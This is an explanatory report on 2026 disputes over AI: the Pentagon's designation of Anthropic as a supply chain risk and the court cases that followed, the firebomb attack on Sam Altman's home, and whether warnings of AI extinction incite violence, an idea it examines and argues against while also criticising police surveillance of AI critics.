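In March 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, formally declared Anthropic's model Claude a "supply chain risk", and his department ordered its removal within 180 days. Officials had mainly used such powers against foreign suppliers. Anthropic's contracts barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans, and in February the company had refused Hegseth's demand that it allow all lawful uses.

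Anthropic went to court and argued that the government was punishing it for its views, and in August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, agreed. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) reports Lin's finding that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising the government, and had no real basis for thinking it would sabotage its model.

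Hegseth had acted under a second, broader law, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld his designation of Anthropic under it by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the definition of a risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges accepted that Anthropic's statements on AI safety were protected speech, but found that Hegseth had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

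The rulings can both stand because they concern separate designations under separate laws, but they give conflicting impressions of why the government acted. Any customer may take its business elsewhere when a supplier refuses to sign, but the word "risk" added an accusation to that decision. The majority itself had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law was aimed at deceptive acts such as sabotage, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or face the same label. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects that the court probably will.

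## Does catastrophic language lead to violence?

The most serious accusation against people who warn of extinction is that their warnings will get somebody killed. A listener who believes that a few companies are about to kill his family might try to stop them by force. In April 2026, several powerful people said that this had just happened.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. It started a small fire at a gate and hurt nobody. Later that morning police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn the building down.

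Federal prosecutors allege that the man accused in the Molotov cocktail attack on OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home had travelled from Texas to kill Altman (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*). They say he was carrying a document in which he called for killing AI executives and investors. He also allegedly wrote in it about "our impending extinction" (Associated Press, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged with*, 2026).

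California charged him with attempting to murder Altman and a security guard and with attempted arson, which together carry 19 years to life in prison. The federal charges concern explosives and an unregistered firearm and carry maximum sentences of 20 and 10 years, respectively. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May, according to the Associated Press article *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*. The law presumes him innocent.

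His family and lawyer explain the attack differently. His parents said he had "been suffering recently from a mental illness crisis" and that they had been trying to get him treatment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best" and accused prosecutors of exploiting a vulnerable young man. The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, replied that the evidence showed an intent to murder.

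In July the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which lets some defendants get treatment instead of standing trial. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (2026) reported that the defence was not asking for diversion at that stage, and that Ward said he had been in acute psychosis at the time. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. No reports of a trial or verdict seem to have appeared by early December.

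Both accounts of his motive can be true. Delusions often reflect the surrounding culture, so a person in psychosis in 2026 might well fixate on AI. That makes it very hard to know what he would have done if he had never read about extinction.

Two news outlets made the attack sound worse by leaving out a condition. The US attorney, Craig Missakian, said he would treat it as domestic terrorism "if the evidence shows" that the accused meant to change public policy or coerce officials. Bloomberg Government reported that he was already treating it that way, and the Associated Press also left out the "if".

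Some outlets also counted two attacks. *After attacks on Sam Altman’s home, experts see parallels to the Industrial* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described gunfire two days later as an attack on the house, while noting that the motive was unclear. Police charged two people with negligently firing a gun nearby, and OpenAI told Fox News that the incident had no connection to Altman. So the evidence supports only one attack on his home.

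### A break inside Stop AI

A few months earlier, some campaigners had feared that one of their own would become violent. Stop AI is a small group in the San Francisco Bay Area whose members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. It calls itself non-violent and is separate from the better-known PauseAI and ControlAI.

In November 2025 Stop AI announced that a co-founder had renounced nonviolence and had assaulted another member who refused to give him access to money. The member feared that the co-founder might get a weapon and use it against people who build AI. Stop AI expelled him, told the police and warned the large AI companies. He then disappeared, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. He missed a court hearing the same day, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest. Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat, but callers told police that he had threatened to murder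 people at OpenAI. Police were still looking for him in early December.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who tells the story in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, blames the group's language. The co-founder had said on a podcast that a criminal record didn't matter if everyone would soon be dead. Another co-founder wrote in 2024 that many AI developers would be shot if people treated them in proportion to the danger they were causing. Few advocates of a slowdown talk like this, but it probably had some influence on the people who did so every day.

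But the people who reported him to the police also believed that AI would kill everyone. They had known him for a long time and noticed the change before anyone else could. The case may be evidence both that belief in extinction can help push someone towards violence and that people who share the belief can recognise the danger and act on it.

### Who blamed whom

Hours after the attack on his home, Altman wrote that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives". TechRadar's *Sam Altman’s weekend* shows that he was complaining about an "incendiary" article, a New Yorker profile in which former colleagues and others questioned his honesty, though people have since quoted the line as a comment on extinction warnings. In the same post, he called fear of AI "justified" and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric".

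Others blamed the people who warn of extinction. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, wrote that "doomers" should look hard at "what they have helped incite" (*Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences" (Fortune, 2026).

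They had some evidence. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that a Substack account in the accused man's name had carried posts about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. PauseAI said he had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None contained an explicit call for violence, though one was "ambiguous", and he had no role in the group. Weiss-Blatt read some of his posts and concluded that he had gone through "a long radicalization process". He appears to have read the warnings, but many other people have read them without hurting anyone.

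Safety groups immediately condemned the attack. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, said violence and intimidation had "no place in the conversation". Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, rejected collective blame but acknowledged that people could misread arguments about such high stakes as a justification for extreme action. He said preventing radicalisation therefore had to be "an active, ongoing effort".

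Some journalists replied that AI executives had long used such language themselves. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, a reply to Altman's call for calm, notes that in 2015 he called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Gizmodo similarly replied to Lehane that executives had spent years spreading the same warnings and were now telling everyone to calm down. The charge of hypocrisy is fair, but it doesn't settle whether such language is dangerous.

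In *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack*, Wright (2026) argues that speakers are not morally responsible for violence they neither support nor mean to encourage, and that holding them legally responsible would threaten democracy. But he thinks it is legitimate to ask whether some kinds of speech make violence more likely, because honest speakers could then choose their words more carefully.

Wright suggests another cause is that people who fear AI see rich men spending heavily to defeat laws that might control it, and may conclude that they can't get such laws through ordinary politics. He sees no reason to give Yudkowsky's arguments more weight than this in explaining the attack. Platformer likewise argues that people who believe they can restrain AI companies through votes and laws are much less likely to turn to violence. Like Krishnan's explanation, both are guesses about one man's mind,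 but they matter for what campaigners should do.

Not all the violence was about extinction. Days before the attack in San Francisco, someone fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a local data centre, and left a note reading "No data centers". Police didn't announce a suspect or a motive. The Bridging Divides Initiative, a Princeton group that tracks political violence, had counted at least six cases in a year of local officials being threatened or harassed over AI policy or data centres. People can evidently become furious about electricity bills and noise without being worried about superintelligence.

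### Does belief in extinction justify violence?

Krishnan called the attack "the logical outcome" of the message of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. If he meant this literally, it is a claim about an argument. To get from the book to a firebomb, a reader would have to accept all of the following:

- AI companies will probably kill everyone unless somebody stops them.
- People may use force to protect others from a deadly threat if nothing else will work.
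- Lawful methods won't stop the companies.
- Violence will.

The book argues that superintelligence is dangerous, but it does not follow that violence would reduce the danger. The argument for violence can seem tempting because most people already accept some version of the principle about protecting others. But the book's own reasoning counts against it. If the threat comes from *anyone* building superintelligence, attacking one company's staff achieves almost nothing, since thousands of people at rival companies and in other countries know much the same things.

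Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty, which would need support from governments and voters. Violence would probably drive both away. John Sherman, who makes podcasts about AI risk, publicly told the missing Stop AI co-founder that violence "would fail miserably, with terrible consequences for the movement". In 2006, the political scientist Max Abrahms found that 28 terrorist groups had achieved only 7% of their policy goals. Those groups mostly wanted territory or a change of government, so the comparison with AI is loose.

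In two experiments from 2022, however, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found that a faction using radical tactics could make a moderate faction in the same movement more popular, apparently by making the moderates look reasonable. But participants read a description that separated the factions. In real life, opponents have an incentive to treat them as one, and Krishnan was blaming "doomers" in general within two days.

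People who think about enormous stakes can also fool themselves with arithmetic. If eight billion lives depend on the outcome, even a tiny chance of success may seem to justify any harm. But the risk of failure has to be weighted by the same eight billion lives, because an attack that discredits people trying to reduce the danger would make extinction more likely.

Even if violence worked, it would be wrong. The law and most moral traditions allow a private person to use deadly force only against an immediate threat, and an executive at home poses no such threat. The attacker would also risk the lives of guards, relatives and neighbours because of a disputed forecast, which the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey gave a 5% chance of coming true.

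The same reasoning would justify violence by the other side. Marc Andreessen calls deaths that a blocked AI could have prevented "a form of murder". If sincerely believing that others are causing mass death entitled people to kill, an accelerationist would be as justified in attacking a regulator as a frightened student would be in attacking Altman. Almost nobody thinks such an attack follows logically from Andreessen's essay.

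Critics can cite one awkward text, a 2023 Time article in which Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He was describing how states might enforce an international agreement, as they might against a secret nuclear plant. Such a strike could start a war, and many people reasonably find the proposal reckless. But a proposal for governments to enforce a treaty does not authorise private citizens to use force.

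### What research on political violence can tell us

Hardly anyone has studied violence over AI, because there has been so little of it. Research on violence over other issues helps somewhat, though it often concerns a different kind of language.

The most relevant research is probably that of Susan Benesch, a human rights lawyer who studies what she calls dangerous speech. She found that before mass killings, speakers often tell an audience that another group is about to attack it, which makes violence look like self-defence. One Stop AI organiser came close to this when he wrote of OpenAI, "These people want to see you dead". The one-sentence statement of 2023 doesn't resemble such speech, because it names no enemy. Benesch also stresses that the danger depends on who is speaking, how frightened the listeners already are and whether violence is familiar to them, as well as on the words.

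In experiments published in 2014, the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe found that violent metaphors, such as promises to "fight" for voters, increased support for political violence mainly among people who already had aggressive personalities. That fits the common-sense view that words harmless to most listeners can be bad for a few. But Kalmoe measured attitudes, not acts, and a warning that machines may kill everyone isn't a violent metaphor.

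Dehumanising language may contribute less to this kind of violence than people assume. In 2017 the psychologists Tage Rai, Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham reported that people who saw victims as less than human were more willing to harm them for gain, but no more willing to harm them for moral reasons. Someone who wants to punish a wrongdoer needs to see him as a person who could have chosen otherwise. The letter to Altman that prosecutors attribute to the accused fits this pattern, because its writer tells him to "redeem yourself" if he survives. If this pattern holds, describing executives as knowing murderers could be riskier than calling them monsters.

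Individual vulnerability also matters. Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert studied 119 people who had planned or carried out terrorism alone or nearly alone. About a third had a history of mental illness, a much higher share than researchers usually find among members of organised terrorist groups. Very few people with mental illness ever commit political violence, so this does not show that they are generally dangerous. In most cases, family or friends knew of the person's intentions beforehand. That finding is useful in practice because it means that people around a potential attacker can often intervene, as Stop AI tried to do.

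Robert Pape, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a growing number of Americans tolerate violence against officials or corporations, and that violence over AI wouldn't surprise him. Sean Westwood and colleagues argued in 2022 that surveys exaggerate support for political violence, because inattentive people answer at random and questions about "violence" are vague. Support fell sharply when the researchers asked about specific crimes. Approving of violence in a survey is also very different from committing it.

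A few cases can't show whether extinction warnings cause attacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that America would average one attack a year on AI executives without the warnings and three with them. In a year with exactly one attack, the evidence would favour the view that warnings make no difference, since one attack is about 2.5 times as likely if the average is one as if it is three. Two attacks would slightly favour the view that warnings lead to more attacks, so the conclusion could depend on whether somebody counts a stray gunshot near Altman's house as an attack.

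The rarity of attacks doesn't prove that words are harmless, either. In October 2025 about half of American adults told pollsters that AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, so belief in the danger clearly leads almost nobody to violence. But a message that reached a hundred million people could triple the number of attackers, leading to three victims instead of one, for example, and still leave 99.99999% of its audience peaceful.

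### Warning, accusing and calling for harm

People arguing over blame often group very different statements together as "rhetoric". A scientist who says superintelligence might kill everyone is warning of a danger. Jacob Coxon went further in September when he accused two named companies of gambling with people's lives. Neither asked anyone to hurt an executive, but prosecutors say the accused man did in his document.

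American law draws its line close to the last of these. Since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* in 1969, the government can punish people for advocating violence only if they intend to produce imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. Threats are covered by a separate rule. In the 1990s anti-abortion activists made "wanted" posters of doctors and helped put doctors' details on a website, where the names of those who had been murdered were crossed out. The posters contained no explicit threat, but in 2002 a federal appeals court ruled by six votes to five that they amounted to threats because doctors had been killed after appearing on similar posters.

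That case suggests where accusation becomes dangerous. Coxon's readers could respond by calling a legislator, selling shares or refusing to work for Anthropic. A list of executives' home addresses does not help with any of these. Calling a particular person a murderer falls between the two, because it is usually lawful but invites the listener to think about self-defence.

Campaigners can therefore criticise a company's decisions, leave people's homes and families out of it, say plainly that violence would be wrong as well as useless, and tell listeners what they can lawfully do, all without hiding what they believe. Offering a lawful remedy that seems to have a chance weakens one of a would-be attacker's premises, that nothing else will work, whereas despair supports it. In this respect, Yudkowsky's remark that anything short of a treaty would be a "consolation prize on the way to death"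 is more worrying than his estimate of the danger, though his book's website does give readers something peaceful to do, which is to pledge to march on Washington.

None of this is a good reason to stop warning people. If the warnings are even partly right, suppressing them because one listener in many millions might turn violent would do far more harm than good. It would also be unlikely to work, since the leaders of AI companies give such warnings too and would also have to stop.

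### When police treat critics as a threat

The charge of incitement can also do harm. If officials come to see opposition to AI as a step towards terrorism, they may start watching people who have only written a post or attended a meeting.

In December 2025, before the attack on Altman's home, the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a fusion centre inside Philadelphia's police department, warned that violent extremists were "likely interested in targeting" data centres. It sent the alert through the national network of fusion centres, which share intelligence among local, state and federal agencies. Sledge and Biddle (2026), in *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI*, reported that the alert's evidence included an anonymous wish to "burn down" data centres, a Facebook meme and references to a revolt against machines in the novel *Dune*. The center's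 analysts admitted that they had no specific information about a plan to attack a data centre in the area.

They also listed "disruptive First Amendment activity" as an indicator of risk from extremists. The First Amendment protects speech and peaceful assembly, so this treats lawful protest as a warning sign. Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in Philadelphia, objected that the centre was associating AI sceptics with terrorists when they were raising "legitimate, popular political concerns". Because the alert was about extremists, it is harder to defend on the grounds that a protest can block a road or turn violent and that preparing for one doesn't make the protesters suspects.

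In 2026 American intelligence documents also used a broader category, "anti-tech violent extremist activity". The journalist Daniel Boguslaw, who has reviewed unpublished reports from the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and fusion centres, argues that security agencies manufacture new threat categories to sustain themselves. Hedges (2026) interviewed him in *How the Trump Admin. Is Expanding the Definition of ‘Terrorism’* and tied the issue to the grassroots movement against data centres and surveillance. That motive is hard to prove, and the danger was not entirely invented, since someone did shoot at a councillor's house. The better objection is that the category groups the gunman with his law-abiding neighbours who opposed the same data centre.

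The FBI and Homeland Security can answer such objections by pointing to their definition of domestic violent extremism. Under that definition, activism, strong rhetoric and even general philosophical approval of violent tactics may not count as extremism, and the Constitution may protect them. This is the right principle, but it is hard to reconcile with an alert that treats disruptive protest as an indicator.

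Trying to find attackers by monitoring angry posts is also a practical mistake. Suppose ten million Americans post angrily about data centres, and ten of them would attack one. A monitoring system that flagged nine of the ten and only 1% of the others would list about 100,000 people, nine of them dangerous. Police could not investigate them all, and the nine would be easier to find by following up specific threats or calls from worried friends.

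Some politicians have gone further than the police. In June, Republican lawmakers asked the FBI to investigate opposition to data centres as a Chinese influence campaign, although Republicans led 55% of that opposition (Collins, 2026, *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-datacenter sentiment as a Chinese psyop*). Companies also have an interest in watching their critics. *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) reported in September on a system for following anti-AI activism. A company whose industry has received death threats has good reason to look out for more, but most activists have never threatened anybody.

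Gliha and Freeman (2026), in *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*, described local officials receiving threats as opposition spread, and residents facing arrest at public meetings. Extremism researchers also see a danger, though the title of GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) is rightly cautious in saying "may". Police should investigate a person who threatens a councillor. But if they also remove people who merely shout at a planning meeting, or put them on a list, they risk persuading more opponents that lawful methods don't work.
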